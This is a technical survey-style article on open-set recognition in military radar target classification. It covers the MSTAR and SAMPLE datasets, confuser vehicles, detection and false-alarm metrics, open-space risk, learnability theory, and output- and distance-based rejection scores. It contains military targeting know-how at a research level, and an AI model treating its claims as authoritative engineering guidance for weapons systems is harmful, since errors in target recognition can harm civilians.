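# Open-set recognition and confuser vehicles in military target classification

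## Target recognition, confusers and the MSTAR data

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and identifies military targets in sensor data, such as radar images or thermal video. Developers train it on a fixed list of vehicle types and usually score it on how often it correctly identifies vehicles from that list. In use, the sensor data also contains objects that are not on the list, including civilian trucks, bulldozers, enemy decoys, and military vehicles that nobody had images of. The software should reject all of these. Researchers use the term open-set recognition for identifying the listed targets and rejecting everything else. A closed-set test uses only images of listed targets, so it does not measure how well the software rejects other objects.

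Much of the public research on this problem uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from echoes collected along the sensor's path. Most of that research relies on one set of images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US collected in 1995 and 1996. Kechagias-Stamatis (2020) surveyed SAR recognition methods and found that MSTAR was the most cited dataset in the field. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) still evaluated their classifiers on it in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*.

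### From radar scene to named vehicle

A single SAR image may cover a square kilometre or more, and a vehicle takes up a tiny part of it. Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross describe the usual solution in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, which documents a test package that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) released in 2003. A prescreener, a fast and rather crude detector, runs over the whole scene and marks the spots that might be targets. The software cuts a small image, called a chip, around each spot. A chip covers perhaps a few hundred square metres and may not contain a target. A slower program, the classifier, then works through the chips one at a time. In a full system, it gives each chip a name from the target list or rejects it.

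Many systems put another stage between the prescreener and the classifier. *Discriminating Targets from Clutter* (Kreithen et al., 1993) describes the three-stage design of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The prescreener rejects only the natural background that looks nothing like a target. The discriminator should then remove the rest of the natural background and pass on only man-made objects. The classifier, described in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak et al., 1993), compares each remaining detection with stored patterns, rejects the man-made objects that are not targets, and sorts the others into tanks, armoured personnel carriers and howitzers.

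The overall design has changed less since then than its components have. *Next-Gen SAR ATR* (Bray and Erteza, 2021) describes a processing chain from Sandia National Laboratories, the US laboratory whose radar also recorded the MSTAR images. A "cuer" finds candidate locations, a machine-learning "clutter culler" discards some of them, an indexer proposes what each remaining one might be, and an identifier makes the final match. The early stages look for anything "vehicle-like", meaning more like a vehicle than a building or natural background.

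The early stages are designed to pass anything that looks like a vehicle, so the last stage has to reject a truck that is not on the target list. Even a prescreener that removes every tree and barn will not filter out a bulldozer. Bray and Erteza add that the identifier in an older Sandia system cannot calculate a correct confidence without the ratio of targets to confusers.

### What a SAR image shows

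A SAR sensor sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. The frequency sweep within each pulse separates objects by distance, and the Doppler shifts from the sensor's motion separate them along its path. Processing turns the echoes into a map of how strongly each patch of ground reflected the radar. Armed forces favor SAR for finding vehicles because it works at night and in bad weather, and because man-made metal structures give the strongest echoes.

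In a synthetic aperture radar image, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, most of them reflections from flat plates and corners, often with a dark radar shadow behind it. At MSTAR's resolution of one foot, a tank seven metres long and three and a half metres wide covers about 23 by 12 resolution cells, fewer than 300 in all.

Those bright points depend heavily on the direction of view. A flat metal plate acts like a mirror and returns a strong echo only when it faces the radar, so a small turn of the vehicle can remove one bright point and create another. Researchers therefore record the azimuth, which is the horizontal direction from which the radar views the vehicle, and the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, for every image. Camus and colleagues list other causes of variation, including turrets and doors that move, fuel tanks that crews add or remove,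 and waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground before returning. The MSTAR radar had a wavelength of about three centimetres, so even a small hatch can alter the image.

A classifier has to accept a wide range of images as the same tank, yet reject a truck whose image from some direction may fall within that range.

### Listed targets, confusers, clutter and decoys

A listed target is a vehicle type that developers have trained the classifier to name. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) calls listed targets "mission targets", and many papers on open-set recognition call them "known classes".

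A confuser resembles a target but is not on the target list. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives a narrower definition from AFRL's testing centre, which describes a confuser as a target-like object that experimenters include in a test to find out whether the system mistakes it for a target. Flynn and colleagues divide confusers by whether they are used in training. Developers include an in-library confuser in the training data, with its name hidden, as an example of something to reject. An out-of-library confuser is of a type that appears only in the test, which is closer to meeting an unforeseen vehicle in the field.

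Clutter is the background that gives target-like echoes, such as trees, rocks, fences and sheds. The line between clutter and confusers varies by source. In the textbook chapter, clutter includes any target-like object that is not a target, natural or man-made, while Wise and colleagues at one point list clutter among the confusers. The simplest usage is to keep "clutter" for background and "confuser" for vehicles and other objects that could be mistaken for a target.

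A decoy is an object that someone has built or placed so that an observer will mistake it for a target, such as an inflatable tank. A bulldozer that resembles a tank on radar is a confuser but not a decoy, because nobody intended it to deceive.

All of these labels depend on the list. A T-62 tank is a listed target for one classifier and a confuser for another whose developers left it out. *Definitions and Performance Measures* raises the question of whether a scorer should count a correct detection or a false alarm when a system reports a military vehicle that is not on its list. Some test designers avoid the question with a "don't care" class that has no effect on the score. From here on, any unlisted object that a system declares to be a listed target counts as a false alarm, even if it is an enemy tank.

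### Pd, Pfa and the ROC curve

A system decides whether to accept an image by computing a rejection score and comparing it with a threshold. In the example below, a higher score means a more target-like image, so the system accepts images that score above the threshold and rejects the others.

The probability of detection, Pd, is the share of targets that the system declares to be targets. The probability of false alarm, Pfa, is the share of non-targets that it declares to be targets. A false rejection is a listed target that the system does not declare to be a target, so the false-rejection rate is 1 − Pd.

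Suppose a test contains four listed targets, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five confusers, with scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The result depends on where the operator sets the threshold:

| Threshold | Pd | False-rejection rate | Pfa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 of 5 = 0 |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 of 5 = 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 = 1.00 | 0 | 2 of 5 = 0.40 |

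With a lower threshold, the system accepts more targets but also more confusers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed in the 1950s, plots the probability of detection (Pd) against the probability of false alarm (Pfa) at every threshold. Pd means little on its own, because a system that accepts everything has a Pd of 1.

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, with ties counting as half. The four targets and five confusers here form 20 pairs. The targets at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all five confusers, the target at 0.6 outscores four, and the target at 0.4 outscores three. The target scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

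*Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that two curves with quite different shapes can have the same area. Suppose a second system ranks one target first, one confuser second, the other three targets next and the remaining confusers last. It also gets 17 pairs right, so its AUROC is also 0.85. With no false alarms allowed, it finds one of the four targets, while the first system finds two. With one false alarm allowed, it finds all four, while the first system finds three. An operator who can tolerate very few false alarms therefore cannot use AUROC to choose between the two systems.

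Pfa also differs from the false-alarm rate per square kilometre, which the same chapter defines separately. That rate depends on how many confusing objects are in the area and how many of them the prescreener passes to the classifier. In a test of the classifier alone, the denominator of Pfa is the number of non-target chips in the test set.

The meaning of "positive" varies between papers. In the textbook chapter, a positive is a declared target, so a false positive is a false alarm. For Flynn and colleagues, a true positive is a confuser that the system correctly flags, and a false positive is a real target that it flags as a confuser. At the 0.55 threshold above, the chapter's convention gives a true-positive rate of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, while Flynn and colleagues' gives 0.80 and 0.25 for the same nine decisions. The AUROC is 0.85 under both conventions because the same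 pairs are in the right order. Comparing false-positive rates from different papers may therefore mean comparing false alarms with false rejections. In what follows, a positive is always a declared target, and Pd and Pfa have the meanings given above.

### The public MSTAR images

The public MSTAR images come from two collections, one in September 1995 near Huntsville, Alabama, and the other in November 1996 at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida. Both used the same Sandia radar. Wise and colleagues count 11 object types in the public release, 23 individual objects identified by serial number, and 17,096 target chips, taken at depression angles of about 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees.

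The images are very unevenly spread. The following inventory adds up the counts that Wise and colleagues give for each object. The last column refers to the ten-class benchmark that most researchers use.

| Object | Individual objects | Images | Role in AdaptSAPS | Role in the ten-class benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 11 | 6,694 | Target | Target |
| SLICY test object | 1 | 2,539 | Confuser | Absent |
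| BRDM-2 scout car | 1 | 1,415 | Target | Target |
| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 1,401 | Target | Target |
| BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 1,285 | Target | Target |
| 2S1 self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 1,164 | Target | Target |
| D7 bulldozer | 1 | 573 | Confuser | Target |
| ZIL-131 truck | 1 | 573 | Confuser | Target |
| T-62 tank | 1 | 572 | Target | Target |
| BTR-60 personnel carrier | 1 | 451 | Target | Target |
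| BTR-70 personnel carrier | 1 | 429 | Target | Target |

AFRL reserved three of the eleven as confusers: the bulldozer, the truck and SLICY. SLICY is a test object, not a vehicle. Engineers machined it from simple reflecting shapes, such as flat plates, corners and cylinders, so that developers could check their software against known echoes. It accounts for 2,539 of the 3,685 confuser images, more than two thirds, which leaves 1,146 images of the two unlisted vehicles.

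Those 1,146 images show two vehicles, one bulldozer and one truck. Each appears in 299 images at a depression angle of 17 degrees and 274 at 15 degrees. Within each set, the view moves around the vehicle in steps of just over a degree, so the images vary with the angle, but they include no second bulldozer or other make of truck. By contrast, the T-72 images show eleven different tanks, some with extra fuel barrels or reactive armour.

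The release also has 100 large scenes without targets. AFRL ran a prescreener over them and obtained 1,160 target-like clutter chips by the count in the text, or 1,159 if one adds up the six categories:

| Clutter category | Examples | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated man-made object | Small building, vehicle | 345 |
| Isolated natural object | Tree, rock | 310 |
| Man-made edge or corner | Fence, road | 189 |
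| Natural edge or corner | Tree line, stream | 73 |
| Uniform man-made area | Large building, parking lot | 122 |
| Uniform natural area | Grass field, forest canopy | 120 |

The 345 isolated man-made objects may include a few ordinary vehicles. The catalogue lists each chip's category, prescreener score and some pixel statistics, but not vehicle type, so a researcher cannot easily use these chips to study how a system handles a particular kind of civilian truck.

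The ten-class benchmark treats the bulldozer and the truck differently from how AFRL does. In its usual form, as Camus and colleagues describe it, developers train on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees and test on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Kechagias-Stamatis lists the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck as ordinary classes alongside the tanks and personnel carriers, so identifying the D7 counts as a correct answer, just as identifying a T-72 does. The two vehicles account for 548 of the test images, or 17 per cent. Because the benchmark leaves out SLICY and includes both unarmed vehicles as targets, it has no vehicles that a classifier should reject.

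A common smaller benchmark has the same gap. According to *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2021), it uses the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72 for both training and testing, so every test image shows a listed target. Researchers can test how software handles unlisted vehicles by taking some off the list, but their choices differ, and a vehicle that should be rejected in one paper can be one that should be accepted in another. In Bray and Erteza's experiment on separating vehicles from natural clutter, for instance, the D7 represented a target that the software had not trained on, and the right answer was to accept it.

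### SAMPLE and SAMPLE+

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a newer collection that pairs measured MSTAR images of ten vehicle types with simulated images of the same vehicles. The simulated images come from computer models with doors and hatches positioned to match photographs from the original collection. The dataset is meant to help researchers use cheap simulated images to train classifiers that work on measured ones. Camus and colleagues object that its views cover only 10 to 80 degrees of azimuth, less than a fifth of a full circle.

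SAMPLE alone also has ten target types. In *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio (2023) added the rest of the public MSTAR images and defined experiments that include out-of-library confusers. Flynn and colleagues call the enlarged dataset SAMPLE+ and use ten types as listed targets, three as in-library confusers and the rest as out-of-library confusers. SAMPLE's original ten types do not include the bulldozer, the truck, the BRDM-2, the BTR-60 or the T-62, so the enlarged set offers both unarmed and armoured vehicles as possible confusers.

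## Why accuracy on a fixed list says little about unlisted objects

A neural network that developers have trained on three vehicle types produces three numbers for each image, one per type. These raw outputs, called logits, can take any value. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each output and dividing each result by the total:

p(type i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

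Suppose the outputs are 6 for the T-72, 2 for the BMP-2 and 1 for the BTR-70. The exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. The T-72 therefore gets a probability of 403.4/413.5, or 97.6 per cent.

The image may still show a bulldozer. The list has no entry for "something else", so the probabilities of the three listed targets must add up to 100 per cent whatever the image shows. At best, the 97.6 per cent means that the vehicle is probably a T-72 if it is one of the three.

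Softmax also discards the overall level of the outputs. Lowering each output by ten, to −4, −8 and −9, gives exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between outputs matter. An image that matches all three vehicles poorly can therefore get the same 97.6 per cent probability of being a T-72 as a clear picture of one.

### What closed-set accuracy measures

Closed-set accuracy is the share of images of listed targets that a classifier labels correctly. Two classifiers can label all of these images identically and still label every unlisted object differently.

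Two classifiers, A and B, could both correctly name the same 970 images in a test of 1,000 images of listed targets, giving each an accuracy of 97 per cent. Given the 274 MSTAR images of the D7 bulldozer taken at 15 degrees, A might reject them all, for a Pfa of 0, while B calls them all T-72s, for a Pfa of 1. The closed-set test could not have revealed this difference because it included only listed targets.

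Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, write the overall error in a form that makes the omission visible:

overall error = (1 − α) × error on listed objects + α × error on unlisted objects

Here α is the share of unlisted objects among the images the system receives. If α is 0.2, classifier A has an overall error of 0.8 × 0.03, or 2.4 per cent, and classifier B has 2.4 + 20, or 22.4 per cent. In a closed-set test α is zero, so the second term disappears. In the field α is unknown, and it may be large if the prescreener passes many civilian vehicles.

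Developers normally trust a test score because they expect future images to come from the same distribution as the test images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this expectation can fail. In covariate shift, the objects are the same but their appearance changes, as when a crew adds fuel drums to a tank. In semantic shift, new kinds of object appear. A bulldozer is a semantic shift for a classifier that knows only tanks and personnel carriers, and a low error on the old distribution does not imply a low error on bulldozers.

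All of this shows that equal accuracy can go with opposite behaviour on confusers. It doesn't show how often real classifiers differ that much.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the first formal definition of the open-set problem. They treat each image as a point whose coordinates are the features that a classifier measures. The training images of one vehicle type form a cluster of points. A linear support vector machine, a common classifier at the time, draws a flat boundary between that cluster and the other known classes and gives everything on the near side the same label, however far it lies from the cluster. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training data "open space", and they define a risk for it:

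open-space risk = volume of open space labelled as the target / total volume labelled as the target

For example, suppose there are two features, and the T-72 training images fill a circle of radius 1 inside a larger circle of radius 10. Only points inside the larger circle count. One classifier divides the larger circle in half with a straight line and labels the half containing all the training images, an area of 50π, as T-72. The training images cover only π of that area, so the open-space risk, the share of the T-72 area outside the training circle, is 49/50, or 98 per cent. A second classifier also accepts every training image, but it accepts only points within 1.2 of the training circle's centre. It labels an area of 1.44π as T-72, so its risk is 0.44/1.44, or about 31 per cent.

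Scheirer and colleagues propose that a classifier should minimize a weighted sum of this risk and its error on the training data. Requiring a high probability before accepting an image does not achieve the same thing. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that a classifier with this requirement becomes more confident as a point moves away from the decision boundary, so it may be most confident about an unlisted object that resembles nothing in training. They add that older classifiers with a reject option were designed to set aside images that fell between two known classes, not unlisted objects.

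Open-space risk is a ratio of volumes, not a false-alarm rate. If the larger circle in the example had a radius of 100, the first classifier's risk would rise to 99.98 per cent with no change to the classifier. Confusers are also not spread evenly over the feature space. A bulldozer that looks like a tank on radar falls near or inside the tank cluster, and a tighter boundary may not exclude it. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* introduced OpenMax, a rejection method for neural networks, and proved that its open-space risk is bounded. However, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) judge in *COSTARR* that OpenMax did not do much better in experiments than a good closed-set classifier.

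### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how open a test is:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes)]

If developers train a classifier on seven of the ten MSTAR benchmark types and test it on all ten, there are seven training classes, ten testing classes and seven target classes. Openness is then 1 − √(2 × 7 / (10 + 7)), or about 9 per cent. It would be 64 per cent with 100 types in the test, and it is zero when every test type is on the list.

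The formula contains only counts of classes, so the result is 9 per cent whether the three extra types are tanks that closely resemble a listed tank or trucks that resemble nothing on the list. The number of test images of each type does not affect it either. When developers use confusers in training, the result can also fall outside the scale of 0 to 100 that Scheirer and colleagues intended. If they train on all ten types, seven as targets and three as things to reject, openness is −8 per cent.

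Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on the 1,000 object types of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 unlisted types, one close in meaning to the listed types and one distant. Openness, which depends only on the numbers of listed and unlisted types, was 18 per cent for both sets. AUROC, which measures how well a classifier separates listed from unlisted objects, was five to six points lower on the closer set. They then drew unlisted types at random and raised their number from 1,000 to 10,000, which increased openness from 18 to 59 per cent but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. In this experiment, resemblance to the listed types mattered about ten times as much as the number of unlisted types. The choice of confusers in a target recognition test therefore deserves more attention than their number.

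### When rejection is learnable at all

A classifier trained only on listed targets has to recognize other objects as unlisted without having seen examples of them. Fang and colleagues asked when a training method can do this reliably. They define the task as learnable if a single method's error approaches the best achievable error as the number of training images grows, for every combination of listed and unlisted objects in a given family.

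If the family includes every possible combination, the task is not learnable, because the classes can overlap. Suppose that a fifth of all tank images look exactly like a fifth of all bulldozer images. If bulldozers make up 10 per cent of what the system meets, accepting the ambiguous images as tanks causes errors on 2 per cent of all images, and rejecting them causes errors on 18 per cent. If bulldozers make up 90 per cent, the error rates are reversed. The right choice depends on how common bulldozers are, which the system cannot learn from tank images, however many it has.

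*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUROC does not avoid the problem, even though it does not depend on the share of unlisted objects. The ranking that best separates tanks from bulldozers gives low scores to tank images that resemble bulldozers, while the ranking that best separates tanks from trucks gives low scores to different tank images. A method trained without images of either vehicle has no basis for choosing between these rankings.

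The 2022 paper proves that the task can remain unlearnable even when listed and unlisted objects never produce the same image. In that setting, a fully connected network, which is a basic type of neural network, can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 64-by-64-pixel chip with 256 grey levels has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions, so the guarantee has little practical value.

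Fang and colleagues also found conditions for success. If the listed targets come from a limited number of known distributions, success requires a single rule that works nearly as well as possible on both the listed targets and every collection of unlisted objects that might appear with them. Unlisted images that differ clearly from the listed classes in both content and style are a favourable case. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

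Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a less pessimistic result by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the number of training images needed depend on the distribution, whereas the stricter definition requires one number that works for all distributions.

| Assumption | Learnable in the relaxed sense? | Learnable with a number of images fixed in advance? |
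|---|---|---|
| Listed and unlisted images do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the listed images also lie within a region of known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, with the same condition on size |

The second row has a simple proof. If every unlisted image lies more than a distance τ from every listed one, a classifier can accept everything within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It will never accept an unlisted object, and as the training set grows it will accept nearly all listed images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed on benchmarks because the data happens to have helpful properties of this kind.

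A developer has to know τ to use this rule, but nobody can measure the gap between a T-72 and a vehicle that nobody has imaged. The gap is also likely to be smallest for confusers, since they resemble targets by definition.

### Whether better classifiers reject better

Vaze and colleagues provide the best evidence that accuracy on listed classes is informative about unlisted ones. They trained classifiers with three methods on standard collections of small images, leaving some classes out of training each time. The classifiers' accuracy on the listed classes had a correlation of 0.95 with their AUROC for separating listed from unlisted classes. On ImageNet, across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unlisted classes similar to the listed ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

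Vaze and colleagues also used this link to improve the rejection of unlisted objects. The usual baseline rejects images whose highest softmax probability is low, and earlier work had reported an AUROC of 0.577 for it on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They kept this rule but trained the classifier for longer, with more varied images and other improvements meant to raise accuracy. AUROC rose to 0.827, above the 0.793 reported for the best specialized method. A developer with a mediocre classifier may therefore gain more from improving it than from adding an elaborate rejection method.

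Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on 80 per cent of the images to which it assigns 80 per cent confidence. They expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a more reliable sign of an unfamiliar image. But calibration describes only the classifier's answers on listed classes, so a classifier could be perfectly calibrated on the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70 and still label a bulldozer as one of them with 97.6 per cent confidence.

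The correlation is a tendency across many classifiers, and individual classifiers can depart from it considerably. A correlation of 0.63 means that differences in accuracy account for about 40 per cent of the variation in AUROC. The 0.95 correlation pools several datasets, so part of it probably reflects differences in how difficult the data are. Handwritten digits are easy both to classify and to separate from other digits, while the TinyImageNet classes are hard in both respects.

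Vaze and colleagues' results on bird species include a milder example of the difference between classifiers A and B. Two systems had accuracies of 85.9 and 86.2 per cent, but their AUROCs on the easier unlisted species were 0.835 and 0.883. The more accurate system's AUROC dropped to 0.793 on unlisted species that shared more visible traits with the listed ones, although its accuracy was still 86.2 per cent.

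Accuracy has some value for choosing between classifiers, especially similar ones compared on the same data. It does not determine the false-alarm rate, which depends on the confusers and the threshold.

### The 2025 critique

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no scoring rule can fully fix a classifier trained only on listed classes, because its training does not require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if it has a feature that happens to separate the two animals.

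In one experiment, a network trained to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95 per cent accuracy. It was then tested on dogs, using each image's distance from the training classes in the network's feature space to detect unlisted objects. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network produced almost the same features for cats and dogs because its training had never required it to tell them apart.

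Confidence-based scores can also be low when an image clearly shows a listed target but the classifier cannot determine which one. In the three-vehicle example, suppose a BMP-2 seen from an awkward angle produces outputs of 1, 5 and 5. Softmax gives the BMP-2 and the BTR-70 49.5 per cent each. A system that requires 90 per cent confidence would reject this real target but accept the bulldozer at 97.6 per cent. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in ImageNet photographs that fit several listed labels, which confidence-based scores separated from unlisted objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

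The cats and dogs were chosen to be hard, but the problem also appeared in broader tests. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of listed images. With confidence-based scores, the networks also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unlisted images. A language model that was 96.3 per cent accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 92 per cent of the examples from QNLI, a dataset built for a different task.

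Larger models reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. To estimate how well the features could distinguish listed from unlisted objects, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from images of both, which a real system could not do. Even with the largest model, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of unlisted objects was more than 0.05 below a perfect score of 1. They call this shortfall irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might recover some of it.

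Adding an explicit "unseen" class helped only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar objects in the test. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of things to reject. It also rejected bottles and cans, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Another possible remedy is to model the distribution of listed images and reject any image that is improbable under it. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which a perfect model detects unlisted objects less well than a badly wrong one. Listed objects follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unlisted objects follow one of the same width centred on 2. The perfect model of the listed objects gives low scores to values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. The wrong model is centred far to the left, so it gives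 lower scores to larger values, and its AUROC is 0.92. The best rejection score depends on where the unlisted objects are, and the training data do not include that information.

Rabinowitz and colleagues' results suggest that some of the lost information is recoverable. The last layer of a network multiplies the features by a separate set of weights for each class, and many of these weights are close to zero. An unlisted object may have unusual values in the features with near-zero weights, but those values hardly affect the output. For one ImageNet class, the average output was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unlisted images that the network most confidently mistook for it. Rabinowitz and colleagues' method also compares the unweighted features with the class average, and its scores for the two groups were 0.65 and 0.37. The researchers report significant gains over earlier methods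 across five network designs. But the method can use only features that the network has learned, so it would not help where those features are the same for a confuser and a target, as they were for the dogs and cats.

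## How a classifier trained only on targets decides to reject

A developer with no images of confusers can still build a rejection score from two sets of numbers that a network computes for every image: the outputs, one per listed target, and the features, the few hundred values in the layer just before the outputs. Some methods combine the outputs into a single number, and others measure how far an image lies from the training images. A third group changes how the network is trained, still using only images of listed targets.

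### Scores computed from the outputs

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. For the earlier image, with outputs of 6 for the T-72, 2 for the BMP-2 and 1 for the BTR-70, the score is 97.6 per cent.

A classifier can assign a high probability to a meaningless image. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the highest probability averaged 91 per cent, so a threshold of 90 per cent would have let through much of the noise. The highest probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was even higher for most real digits. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold by looking at the scores of real targets.

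A second score is the largest raw output, without softmax, which is 6 for this image. Vaze and colleagues combined this score with their better-trained classifiers and set new records on four of six standard benchmarks.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a third score that uses all the outputs:

energy score = ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

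The energy score for this image is ln(413.5), or 6.02. The name comes from physics, where the energy is the negative of this quantity and is lower for more probable states. The score is never below the largest output and exceeds it by at most the natural logarithm of the number of listed targets, which is 1.1 for three targets.

The three scores are closely related:

ln(highest softmax probability) = largest output − energy score

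Here that is 6 − 6.02, or −0.02, which is the logarithm of 0.976. Liu and colleagues point out that both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the useful information. Four sets of outputs show the effect:

| Outputs (T-72, BMP-2, BTR-70) | Highest softmax probability | Largest output | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 97.6% | 6 | 6.02 |
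| −4, −8, −9 | 97.6% | −4 | −3.98 |
| 1, 5, 5 | 49.5% | 5 | 5.70 |
| 12, 4, 2 | 99.96% | 12 | 12.00 |

The second image is the earlier one that matched all three vehicles poorly, and its largest output and energy score are each ten lower than the first image's. The third is the earlier image of a BMP-2 seen from an awkward angle. A softmax threshold of 90 per cent rejects this third image, but an energy threshold of 5.5 accepts it.

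All three scores are highest for the fourth image, which may not show a target. The last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, so doubling every feature doubles the outputs, apart from a small constant. An unlisted truck with large metal panels facing the radar might produce the same mix of features as a T-72, only stronger, and would then get a higher T-72 output than any real T-72 does.

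Liu and colleagues compared the softmax and energy scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of listed images, the network accepted an average of 51 per cent of unlisted images using softmax and 33 per cent using energy. The average AUROC was only slightly higher with energy, at 0.919 compared with 0.909. The energy score is therefore a better default, but it separated photographs of textures from listed images less well, with an AUROC of 0.852 compared with 0.885 for softmax.

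The largest output and the energy score should catch confusers that show few of the patterns the network has learned, such as a small civilian car. The softmax score should catch confusers that fall between two listed types. All three measures are likely to miss a T-62 when the T-72 is on the list, because the two tanks share many of the patterns that raise the T-72 output. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw a similar effect in text. Their network for labelling parts of speech in news articles had an AUROC of 0.80 when separating news from tweets, but only 0.61 when separating news from blog posts, which are closer in style to news.

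### Distance to the class means

Distance scores compare features. The simplest version averages the features of all T-72 training images, does the same for each other listed target, and measures the straight-line distance from a new image to the nearest average. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the straight-line distance with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies:

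squared distance to type c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average for type c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the features vary around their averages and how they vary together. The rejection score is the negative of the smallest squared distance, so a higher score again means a more target-like image.

Suppose a classifier uses two unrelated features. The first varies a lot as a tank turns, with a standard deviation of 3, and the second hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One image differs from the T-72 average by 3 in the first feature only, and another differs by 3 in the second only. Both are a straight-line distance of 3 from the average, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is (3/3)², or 1, for the first image and (3/0.5)², or 36, for the second. The second image is therefore much less likely to be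 a T-72.

This score amounts to modelling the listed targets as a Gaussian mixture, with one bell-shaped cloud of points per vehicle type. The logarithm of a cloud's density at any point is a constant minus half the squared distance to the cloud's average. Lee and colleagues use the same covariance matrix Σ for every type, so the constant is also the same, and the cloud with the nearest average has the highest density at that point. If the T-72 images come from several tanks but the BTR-70 images come from one vehicle, the shared Σ exaggerates the normal variation of the BTR-70, and the system accepts too many confusers as BTR-70s.

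A developer could instead fit a separate covariance matrix for each vehicle type, or several clusters for one vehicle to cover its front and side views, but the amount of data limits both options. A covariance matrix for 256 features has 32,896 distinct entries, and the usual MSTAR training set has only about 230 images of a BTR-70. With fewer images than features, the matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot be applied without some simplification.

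Lee and colleagues justify the bell-shaped clouds by noting that if the features of each type follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared Σ, the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. However, a softmax classifier can also be accurate on features with other distributions, so its accuracy doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, statistically tested the features of their own network and found that no class followed a Gaussian distribution.

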